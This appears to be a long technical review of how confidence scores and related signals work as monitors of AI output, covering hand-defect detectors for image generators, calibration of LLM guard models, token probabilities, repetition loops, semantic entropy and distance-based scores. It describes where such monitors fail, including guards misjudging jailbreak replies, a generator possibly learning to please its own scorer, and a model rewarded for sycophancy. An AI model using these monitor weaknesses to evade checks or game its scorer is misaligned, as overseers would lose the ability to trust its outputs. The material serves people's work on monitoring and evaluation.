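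| Paper | Generator | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | StyleGAN2, trained on real photographs | 0.433 | 0.693 |
| Yang and colleagues | Small diffusion model, trained on rendered hands | 0.696 | 0.732 |
| *HandRefiner* | Stable Diffusion, hands cropped from the picture | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 0.895 | 0.948 |
| Eum and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 0.897 | 0.901 |

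The large improvement in the first row involves crude hands from a 2019 design, many of which MediaPipe could barely recognize. Confidence is a reasonable measure of progress while the problem is still whether the picture contains a recognizable hand.

Another result from Yang and colleagues supports this reading. When they trained StyleGAN2 on rendered hands, their method raised average confidence from 0.573 to 0.729, but the share of hands scoring at least 0.9 rose only from 36.1% to 36.7%, so most of the improvement was among lower-scoring hands. They caution that MediaPipe is not fully accurate and that a different detector might change their results.

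MediaPipe's confidence in Stable Diffusion's notoriously bad hands averaged about 0.9 even before any improvement. A defect model trained by Chen and colleagues classified 98% of the hands from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as defective. The papers in the table used earlier versions and different prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that MediaPipe gives high confidence to many malformed hands.

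People noticed much more improvement than the rise in confidence scores suggests. *HandRefiner* asked 50 participants to compare 100 original pictures with repaired versions and choose the one with more realistic hands. The repaired version got the most votes in 84 pairs and more than half the votes in 70. In the paper's larger tests, the same method raised average confidence by only about one percentage point.

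Confidence can also rise while another measure of quality gets worse. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion in the ordinary way on their hand pictures, average confidence rose from 0.895 to 0.913, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for the hand regions worsened from 109 to 123. FID measures how far the features of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The evidence is mixed, however, because a related distance measure improved.

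Another weakness of the comparison in *Hand1000* is that MediaPipe's internal features guide the generator's training, and MediaPipe then scores the results. The generator may have learned to produce features that MediaPipe responds to, which would raise the score even if people saw no improvement.

Eum and colleagues provide better support for hand confidence. They compared four methods and asked 40 people which pictures had the best visual quality, with particular attention to the hands:

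| Method | Average hand confidence | Pictures with a detected hand | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGHanD | 0.901 | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| HandRefiner | 0.897 | 64.0% | 23.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.897 | 67.1% | 19.6% |
| ConceptSlider | 0.879 | 72.1% | 10.0% |

The four methods rank in the same order by confidence as by votes, but this is a small comparison, and the scores for HandRefiner and Stable Diffusion differ by only 0.0004. Average confidence can also rank generators correctly even when the score is nearly useless for a single picture, because random differences between pictures largely cancel out. Hand confidence may therefore be of some use to a developer choosing between generators, but not to a monitor checking one output at a time.

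### The hands that drop out of the average

ConceptSlider, which steers a generator with contrasting descriptions such as "realistic" and "distorted", had the lowest average confidence in that table, even though MediaPipe found a hand in more of its pictures than in Stable Diffusion's. This may be partly because the average covers only the hands MediaPipe found.

Suppose a detector discards anything that scores below 0.5, and three hands score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. It reports the first two, which average 0.925. A repair then raises the scores to 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60. The detector now reports all three hands, and their average is 0.82. The average fell even though every score rose, because it now includes the worst hand.

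The same effect can hide damage. If five hands that scored between 0.90 and 0.98 now score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.40, and the detector reports only the first three, the reported average is 0.90, but the average over all five is 0.71.

In the June 2026 study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, MediaPipe's average confidence was only 0.033 lower on the altered copies than on the real photographs, but it also detected hands in fewer of the copies (31%) than of the photographs (41%). If every picture without a detected hand counted as zero, the averages would be about 0.40 for the photographs and 0.29 for the copies, and the difference would more than triple to about 0.11.

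The detection rate was therefore more informative about the alterations than the confidence scores were. A missed hand is still weak evidence of a defect, since MediaPipe also missed many ordinary gloved hands. But if a user asked for a picture of someone waving and the detector finds no hand, the monitor should record that separately, because skipping pictures without a score may leave out the worst hands.

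Eum and colleagues report the detection rate alongside the average, which makes the problem visible but does not show which generator is better when the two measures disagree. In their comparison, HandRefiner had the lowest detection rate but received more votes than Stable Diffusion or ConceptSlider.

### The Inception Score

A widely used measure of generated images rewards classifier confidence directly. Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in 2016. It uses Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures as a group cover many classes:

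$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x_i)}{\bar{p}_k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures, $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability of class $k$ for picture $x_i$, and $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability of that class over all the pictures.

Suppose a generator produces one picture each of a cat, a dog and a rabbit, and these are the only classes. If the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to each picture's correct class, the score is 3, the highest possible with three classes. If it assigns 0.8 to the correct class and 0.1 to each of the other two, the score falls to 1.58. A five-legged dog doesn't lower the score if the classifier is just as confident that it is a dog.

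The score is even less suitable for pictures of people, because ImageNet has very few classes for them. The classifier's probabilities will mostly reflect clothes and objects in the scene, such as a bow tie or a bicycle, which may look normal even when a hand is malformed.

Chen and colleagues computed the Inception Score and FID separately for the defective and defect-free pictures in their dataset. The defective pictures scored better on both measures, and they conclude that neither measure is sensitive to defects. The result doesn't show that defects improve the scores, because both measures tend to be worse on small samples and the defect-free group was probably much smaller, given how many of SDXL's hands were bad. The groups may also have differed in content, for example if close-up portraits more often escaped defects because they showed no hands.

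### Classifiers trained on defects

Models that classify images as "good" or "bad", like HandEval, can detect defects more directly, and their confidence in the "bad" class is a natural anomaly score. Chen and colleagues trained models like this, which classified individual body parts with an average accuracy of 88%, and faces with 86%. Accuracy is a poor measure for hands, because a model that called every SDXL hand bad would nearly always be right. The face model made errors on dramatic expressions, extreme lighting and slight defects around the eyes, and people also disagreed about some of these cases.

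Wang and colleagues trained HandEval on pairs of images showing good and bad hands. To make the bad ones, they ran HandRefiner's repair process in reverse on real photographs. A weak setting distorted the structure of the hand but kept realistic skin, and a strong setting did roughly the opposite. The defects included missing and extra fingers, merged fingers, odd proportions and unnatural textures.

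HandEval passes the picture and MediaPipe's keypoints, encoded as a network of joints, to a language model that can process images. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 pictures from ten generators, which eight experts had rated for hand quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the keypoints, the correlation was 0.63. The best general image-quality model reached 0.55, and PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, was at essentially zero.

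HandEval's correlation of 0.67 comes from only 100 test pictures, so the true value could be anywhere between about 0.55 and 0.77. When Wang and colleagues averaged the scores for each generator, the correlation rose to 0.86, but there were just ten generators. A correlation of 0.67 is useful for ranking pictures, but many individual hands still get the wrong score.

HandEval depends on MediaPipe to locate each hand, so a hand too distorted for MediaPipe to find may never get a score. When a picture has several hands, HandEval averages their scores, so a good hand can partly hide a bad one. A monitor would do better to use the lowest score.

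HADM can also show where the defect is. Wang and colleagues, a different team from HandEval's, trained it on 37,554 pictures from four generators, in which annotators had drawn boxes around defects. One of its two detectors is for badly drawn body parts, including six-fingered hands, and the other is for missing or extra parts, such as a third arm. They also trained both detectors on real photographs for which the correct output was no detections.

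Average precision, the performance measure, summarizes how many of the detector's reports are correct and how many of the defects it finds. A report counted as correct if its box overlapped enough with an annotator's. The detector for badly drawn parts scored 74.5 out of 100 on hands overall, with 80.1 on images from SDXL, 54.4 on Midjourney and 48.2 on DALL-E 3. Midjourney and DALL-E 3 made fewer and subtler errors than SDXL.

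Missing and extra parts were harder to detect, and the detector was usually better at finding extra ones. For example, it scored 37.5 on extra legs and 21.0 on missing legs. The familiarity hypothesis suggests that ordinary detection confidence responds mainly to missing features. If so, a detector trained on defects may be most useful for finding extra parts, which ordinary confidence would overlook.

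The average score of HADM's reports is a poor measure of image quality, again because it leaves out everything the detector did not report. HADM made about 8.5 reports per picture on SDXL images, 0.45 on images from the newer FLUX.1-dev and 0.11 on real portraits. The reports' average scores were 0.31, 0.26 and 0.28. The number of reports fell sharply as the pictures improved, but the average score was slightly higher for real portraits than for FLUX.1-dev images.

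*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) used general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, instead of training a new detector. When asked directly whether a picture contained defects such as deformed or extra body parts, GPT-4o found only 13.5% of the defective pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 43.5%. Newer, stronger models may do better without help.

ArtifactLens uses specialists that each check enlarged parts of the picture for one kind of defect. Each specialist receives ten labelled examples that resemble the picture, along with instructions refined by an automatic search. If any specialist finds a defect, the system flags the whole picture. With this setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 90.6% of the defective pictures across five benchmarks, and 75.5% of the pictures it flagged were defective.

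Burgess and colleagues combine these two figures into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. ArtifactLens scored 0.817 and HADM scored 0.758. ArtifactLens still scored 0.744 with 400 labelled pictures, so developers could adapt it to a new kind of defect with fairly little labelled data. HADM's score ranged from 0.865 on its own benchmark to 0.611 on another, which shows that a defect detector can also do badly when the data change.

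These F1 scores look better than they are because most of the test pictures were defective. The paper lists defect rates of 65% to 71% for the five benchmarks. At those rates, a detector that flagged every picture would have an F1 score of about 0.81, almost the same as ArtifactLens's. Elsewhere, the paper gives the defect rates as 50% to 70%, and at 50% the same detector would score 0.67.

The share of defect-free pictures that ArtifactLens flagged is more relevant to monitoring. The reported averages imply that this share was about 60% if two-thirds of the pictures were defective, and about 30% if half were. Either rate would be far too high for a service that produces mostly good pictures, unless a person or a second system checked the flagged ones.

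Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as a defect. Burgess and colleagues asked ten people to look for malformed hands in 600 pictures from three of the benchmarks. By majority vote, the participants identified only 61.8% of the hands originally labelled defective, with an F1 score of 0.701. They disagreed most about artistic images, scenes with many hands, and pictures in which the hands were small, blurred or partly hidden.

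## Flawed text: what safety classifiers and token probabilities show

Developers train a guard model on the flaw itself, as they do with defect detectors for images. Its confidence is usually above 90%, even for many of its mistakes, but its less confident labels are wrong more often. Another measure of confidence is the probability that the language model assigned to each word of the text it wrote. These probabilities are often somewhat lower for false answers, but they rise when a model gets stuck repeating itself and can stay high when it has learned something false.

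### From two words to a confidence

Most guard models are themselves language models. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get a probability from a guard model, a developer takes the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" where the model gives its verdict and applies the softmax function to those two alone. Logits of 9 for "unsafe" and 6 for "safe" give "unsafe" a probability of 0.95. The guard's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so it is never below 0.5.

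This calculation ignores every token except "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose a garbled input leads the model to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.019 and "safe" 0.001, with the remaining 98% on words that are not verdicts. The result is still 0.019 / 0.020, or 0.95, which does not reflect how little probability the model gave to either verdict.

To block harmful text, a monitor looks for a high probability of "unsafe". Low confidence can warn only of the guard's own mistakes.

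### Guard models are usually very confident

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of whether this confidence matches accuracy. It covered nine guard models and 12 public datasets. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama-Guard. On replies, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a classifier from the HarmBench project.

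On one set of test prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.197 and 0.286. ECE also varied greatly between datasets. Llama-Guard's was 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation data but 0.681 on the harmful requests in HarmBench. An error that large almost certainly means that Llama-Guard confidently labelled most of those requests safe.

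Overconfidence does not explain every high ECE. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 0.349. That F1 score is possible only if at least 86.6% of WildGuard's labels were right. Overconfidence can therefore contribute at most 0.134 to the ECE, and the rest would have to come from labels that were right more often than their confidence suggested.

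Liu and colleagues also split a set of replies to jailbreaks according to which of ten language models had written them. The guard's ECE depended heavily on the writer:

| Guard model | Lowest ECE (writer) | Highest ECE (writer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.105 (Llama 2) | 0.494 (Solar) |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.058 (Qwen) | 0.394 (Zephyr) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 0.030 (Qwen) | 0.301 (Solar) |
| WildGuard | 0.092 (Qwen) | 0.373 (Koala) |
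| MD-Judge | 0.144 (Qwen) | 0.262 (Koala) |

They suggest that training on replies from a single model is partly to blame. Llama-Guard's developers trained it on replies from Llama models, and its calibration was best on Llama 2. But WildGuard and HarmBench-Mistral were trained on more varied replies, and their ECE also differed widely. A developer who switches to a new language model therefore has reason to recheck the guard's calibration, even if the guard has not changed.

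Two small experiments suggest what the guards were responding to. Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was a single space, but only 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe", which asks for nothing harmful. In the second experiment, Llama-Guard3 was supposed to classify the reply, but its output depended mostly on the prompt. When the researchers kept the original prompts and replaced each reply with a space, the average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

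Recalibration helped only a little. Temperature scaling, fitted on a single dataset of prompts, lowered the average ECE on replies by at most 0.033 for eight of the nine guards and raised it for MD-Judge. Another method divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives to a blank text, to cancel any built-in bias toward one label. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241.

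### Sending the least confident labels to a person

Confidence may help a reviewer decide which labels to check first, even when it is badly calibrated. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested this with about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Six general-purpose language models decided whether to flag each text, and Hu computed their confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters.

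The table shows each model's error rate on all the texts and on the half where it was most confident. The last column, calculated from those two rates, is the share of the model's errors that a person would see by reviewing the less confident half. Reviewing a random half would show them 50%.

| Model | ECE | Errors, all texts | Errors, most confident half | Share of errors in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
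| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

For the best model, low confidence was a useful warning of mistakes. Reviewing the least confident fifth of its outputs would catch 57% of its errors, compared with 28% for OLMo-2-7B. The two models have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), so a developer who compared them only on calibration would miss this difference.

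A single ECE can also hide where the errors are. Llama-3.1-8B confidently flagged nearly everything, including 85% of the harmless texts, so its ECE was 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones.

Hu compared these models with four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks. WildGuard (0.069), Aegis (0.083) and Llama Guard 3 (0.094) had a lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) than the average general-purpose model (0.140). Some of that advantage may arise because the training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

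The fourth guard, ShieldGemma, had a worse AURC of 0.174 and missed 50.2% of the harmful texts. Its policy covers only four types of harm. If a text is harmful in some other way, "safe" may be the correct answer under that policy, and there is no particular reason for the guard's confidence to be low.

### Which label better explains the text?

An ordinary guard learns to predict one word, the verdict, and can do this well by relying on a few telling phrases. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard that also has to account for the rest of the text. They started with LLaDA, a language model that fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, and trained it on 40,000 labelled examples.

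To judge a prompt, their model, LLaDA-Guard, works as follows:

1. It hides a random 15% of the prompt's tokens.
2. It estimates the probability of the hidden tokens given the visible ones and the label "safe".
3. It repeats the estimate with the label "unsafe".
4. It averages the results over three random choices of hidden tokens and scales them up to the length of the prompt.

The score is the difference between the two estimates, on a logarithmic scale:

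$$s = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

If both labels are equally likely beforehand, applying the sigmoid function to this score gives the probability of "unsafe". A text that is three times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe" gets a probability of 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. To score a reply, the model hides only the reply's tokens and leaves the user's prompt visible.

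Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards. These are the averages for four of them, with classification measured on six datasets and calibration on those six plus a set of harmless prompts:

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.1384 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.1091 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.0951 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.0875 |

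AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Qwen3Guard had the best AUPRC of the four guards but the worst calibration, while Llama Guard 3 had the worst AUPRC and the second-best calibration. LLaDA-Guard was much better calibrated than Qwen3Guard but only slightly better than Llama Guard 3. However, WildGuard had a lower ECE than LLaDA-Guard on XSTest, a set of prompts that test for excessive caution, and Llama Guard 4 had about half LLaDA-Guard's ECE on the harmless prompts.

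Lek and colleagues also measured the rate of overconfident errors, which is the share of all examples that a classifier labeled wrongly with more than 90% confidence. The rate was low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard. This rate matters more than ECE for a monitor that reviews only low-confidence labels, because it counts errors the monitor would skip.

To see how confidence builds up, they revealed the XSTest prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recomputed the probability of "unsafe" at each step. For guards that predict the verdict directly, this probability often jumped from a low value to near certainty when a suspicious fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. LLaDA-Guard's probability usually rose more gradually. A jump can be correct, since one phrase can be enough to make a prompt unsafe, but it is a weakness if the rest of the prompt makes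 the request harmless, as in one example where the credit card belongs to a fictional character.

Some guards also judged the prompt when they should have judged the reply. The researchers paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of replies labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It made almost no difference to ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies, so separate instructions may be a simpler remedy for this fault than a new kind of guard.

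The scoring method may not be what improved LLaDA-Guard's calibration. When Lek and colleagues made the same trained model predict the verdict directly, its average AUPRC over five datasets fell from 0.916 to 0.889. That comparison did not cover calibration, and it somewhat favored the scoring method because the model had been trained for it. The rival guards also differ from LLaDA-Guard in their underlying models and training data.

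### Repetition loops

The model that wrote a text can also provide a confidence score. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a monitor can average the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. A high average means the wording was predictable from what came before. Predictable text is often good, but it can also be useless, as in a repetition loop, where a model writes the same passage again and again.

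Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit Holtzman and colleagues with bringing the problem of loops in language models to wide attention in 2020, by showing that the models produce dull, repetitive text if they nearly always choose the most likely tokens. Better training data and larger models made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

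Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from a mathematics contest and made them always choose the most probable token. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Looping was much rarer when the models chose tokens more randomly.

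When a model starts to loop, its token probabilities look fairly normal, but they rise as the repetition goes on because the earlier repetitions are evidence about what kind of text this is. Pipis and colleagues showed this with small networks that learned to write out routes through a maze-like graph. At one junction, most training routes returned to the start with probability 0.3. In one version of the training data, one route in a thousand returned to the start every time.

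An ideal predictor would work out the chance that it is in one of those rare looping routes. Each return to the start multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.3, because a return is certain in a looping route and has a probability of 0.3 in an ordinary one. If $n$ is the number of returns so far, then

$$\text{odds of a looping route} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^n$$

The probability of returning is 0.30 before any returns, 0.33 after three in a row, 0.71 after six and 0.996 after ten. The trained networks behaved roughly this way, with their probability of returning climbing towards 1 as a loop continued. Without the rare looping routes in the training data, it stayed about constant. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few pages of repeated text in a language model's training data could have the same effect as these routes.

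Other recent work found the same pattern in real models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) fed a language model a text that repeated one sentence about a cemetery, and the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly approached their maximum. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a reasoning model's probabilities as it entered a loop. The largest logit rose sharply, and entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over possible tokens, fell towards zero. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in speech models. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation, and the more times it had appeared, the more often the models used it again.

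This makes average token probability misleading as a way to detect loops. If a model writes 100 ordinary tokens with an average probability of 0.60 and then 900 looping tokens with an average of 0.99, the average for the whole response is 0.95. The response therefore looks more trustworthy than one that stopped after the first 100 tokens. A monitor could flag unusually high probabilities instead, but correct quotations and routine code can be highly predictable too. Counting repeated phrases, as Pipis and colleagues did, is simpler and more direct.

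Low confidence may still be informative just before a loop starts. Duan and colleagues found that loops of repeated statements often followed a cluster of words such as "But" and "Wait", where the next token was very uncertain. The model had apparently failed to make progress and kept starting again.

The study also measured how often models loop, using 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits. Rates for open reasoning models ranged from 15% to 62%. The 2025 commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped in about 5% of cases with their reasoning mode on, and in none of the study's contest mathematics problems.

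### Confident false answers

Token probabilities measure what a model is likely to write. If many web pages repeat the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, a model trained on them may give "three seconds" a high probability after "A goldfish's memory lasts". The probability would be low only if the training data also contained enough corrections to make another answer likely.

A model that has never learned a minor politician's birthday has to guess. It spreads its probability over many dates, so whichever date it writes will tend to have a low probability. Token probabilities should therefore detect guesses better than they detect learned mistakes.

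*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured confident wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on questions that people had typed into Google. The model was given documents to consult for each question. Its accuracy generally rose with its average token probability, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.318, and many of the wrong answers had an average probability above 0.8.

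Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to use as a warning sign. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason about questions that require combining facts from several documents. It answered 63% correctly, but the average probability of the tokens in its final answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36, which means nearly all of these averages were close to 1. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so its final answer mostly copied what it had already written, much as it would in a loop.

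Yet the same probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, the best result of any method in that test. Small differences between values near 1 were still informative, although a reader treating the values as percentages would have missed them. On six other sets of questions, the AUROC fell to 0.60.

Damani and colleagues also trained the model to state a better confidence. It wrote a number $q$ after each answer, and its reward was

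$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 if the stated confidence is 0.9 but only 0.04 if it is 0.2. This lowered the ECE of the stated confidence to 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and to 0.21 on the six other sets. A model that earned rewards only for correct answers had an ECE of 0.37 and 0.46 respectively. The AUROC was 0.69 and 0.68, so the stated confidence carried over to new questions better than the token probabilities did.

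*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a small test in which rewarding an eight-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts made little difference to its calibration. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a change well within chance variation.

### Disagreement between answers

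A model that is guessing will often give a different answer if someone asks again. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. A monitor collects several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If six of ten answers name Paris, three name Lyon and one names Nice, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten name Paris, it is zero, even if they use ten different wordings. Token probabilities lack this advantage, because a model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" spreads its probability over both.

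Farquhar and colleagues brought the method to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that it can detect confabulations, a subset of false answers, and that it works on new kinds of question. Confabulations are roughly the guesses described above, which vary from one attempt to the next.

Semantic entropy misses false answers that the model gives every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average semantic entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), as expected, but the AUROC was only 0.58.

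In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven benchmarks, usually with ten answers per question. The table gives AUROCs for detecting false answers from GPT-5.4. The graded version of semantic entropy measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into groups. The token score combines the uncertainty of individual tokens with how much confidence varies between answers.

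| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Graded version | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Finance and law | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Long questions about company filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

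Semantic entropy was close to guessing on four of the seven benchmarks. Often, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, which makes the score zero. Among questions with false answers, the share where this happened ranged from 39% on the ambiguous questions to 99% on the financial summaries.

Consistent false beliefs are probably not the only cause. Pawar and colleagues compared numerical representations of the answers' meanings and grouped two answers together if their similarity passed a cutoff. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure could easily pass it. The graded version uses the same similarities without the cutoff, and it scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques. The answers evidently differed in informative ways that the grouping discarded.

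The token score did better than ordinary semantic entropy on every benchmark in the table, though only barely on the ambiguous questions. Each benchmark had only 30 to 200 examples, so small differences may not mean much. Pawar and colleagues also found that, among questions where all the answers fell into one group, 21% to 56% of the false answers, depending on the benchmark, had a lower uncertainty score than the typical true answer. Neither signal would pick out those errors, because the model gave the same false answer each time and gave its words a high probability.

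## Signals that add to or replace confidence

A monitor can compute other scores from a trained model besides confidence. Several of them keep information that softmax discards, and they flag some inputs on which confidence stays high. None of them is best for every network and every kind of input. In a broad test on misbehaving language models, combining these scores with a guard model raised the detection rate by a few percentage points over the guard model alone.

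### Energy and the largest logit

Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. The largest logit, used on its own as a score, also keeps their size. The energy score does the same but combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using it to detect unfamiliar inputs, which should have higher energy. Consider two inputs with the same confidence:

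| Input | Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 10, 7, 6 | 0.94 | 10 | −10.07 |
| Unfamiliar animal | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | −4.07 |

No confidence threshold can separate these inputs, but an energy threshold of −7 does. Confidence fails here because its logarithm equals the largest logit plus the energy, and this sum is about −0.07 for both inputs. Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a monitor needs.

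Liu and colleagues found a similar pair in real data. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a picture from its own test set a confidence of 1.00 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar pictures, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of these pictures accepted at the usual 95% threshold from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

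Energy is also an imperfect signal, because ordinary training can't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have higher energy than familiar ones. Training depends only on the probabilities, and adding 6 to every logit lowers the energy by 6 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs.

Energy also doesn't solve the problem of inputs far from the training data. In the earlier example with logits of $0.5a + 1$ and 0, energy falls from −1.7 at $a = 1$ to −11 at $a = 20$, so the more extreme input looks more familiar. MSP was also usually better than energy at catching a classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs in the video tests described earlier.

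### Distance from the training data

Distance scores use the features that the last layer receives, before it reduces them to logits. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018. A developer averages the features of each class's training examples and measures how much the features typically vary around those averages. The distance from an input to class $c$ is

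$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the input's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the class average and $\Sigma$ is a table of how the features vary, alone and together. The anomaly score is the distance to the closest class.

Unlike ordinary distance, this measure divides by the usual variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class. An input that differs from the average by 2 on the first feature has a distance of (2 / 2)², or 1. The same difference on the second gives (2 / 0.5)², or 16.

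A nearest-neighbour score is simpler. It measures how far the input's features are from those of the *k*-th closest training example:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

This requires no assumption about the shape of each class, but the monitor has to store and search many training examples.

Both scores can detect differences that don't affect the choice of class. In Shah's test on apple leaves, for example, distance to the nearest training images distinguished flowers from leaves much better than confidence did. But the features must contain the difference. When Li and colleagues showed dogs to their network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.54.

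They also estimated the best result that any score based on the features could achieve, by training a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real monitor could not be trained this way because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar pictures it will receive. Even this classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures on difficult test sets.

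Irrelevant features cause further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a known set of unfamiliar pictures, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them ahead of time.

How well the Mahalanobis distance works also depends heavily on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet transformers on a difficult set of unfamiliar pictures. At the usual threshold, the more accurate network wrongly accepted 58% of the pictures, compared with 31% for the less accurate one.

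They trace the problem to the overall size of the features. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class varies in the same way around its average, but in some networks feature size differs greatly between and within classes. Inputs with small features then tend to get small distances, whether or not they are familiar. This may explain why the method often misses plain black or single-color images, which activate few features.

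The proposed remedy is to rescale each input's features to the same overall length before computing the distance, which improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. Rescaling discards the features' size, which is related to the information that energy adds to MSP, so the distance and energy scores may be useful together.

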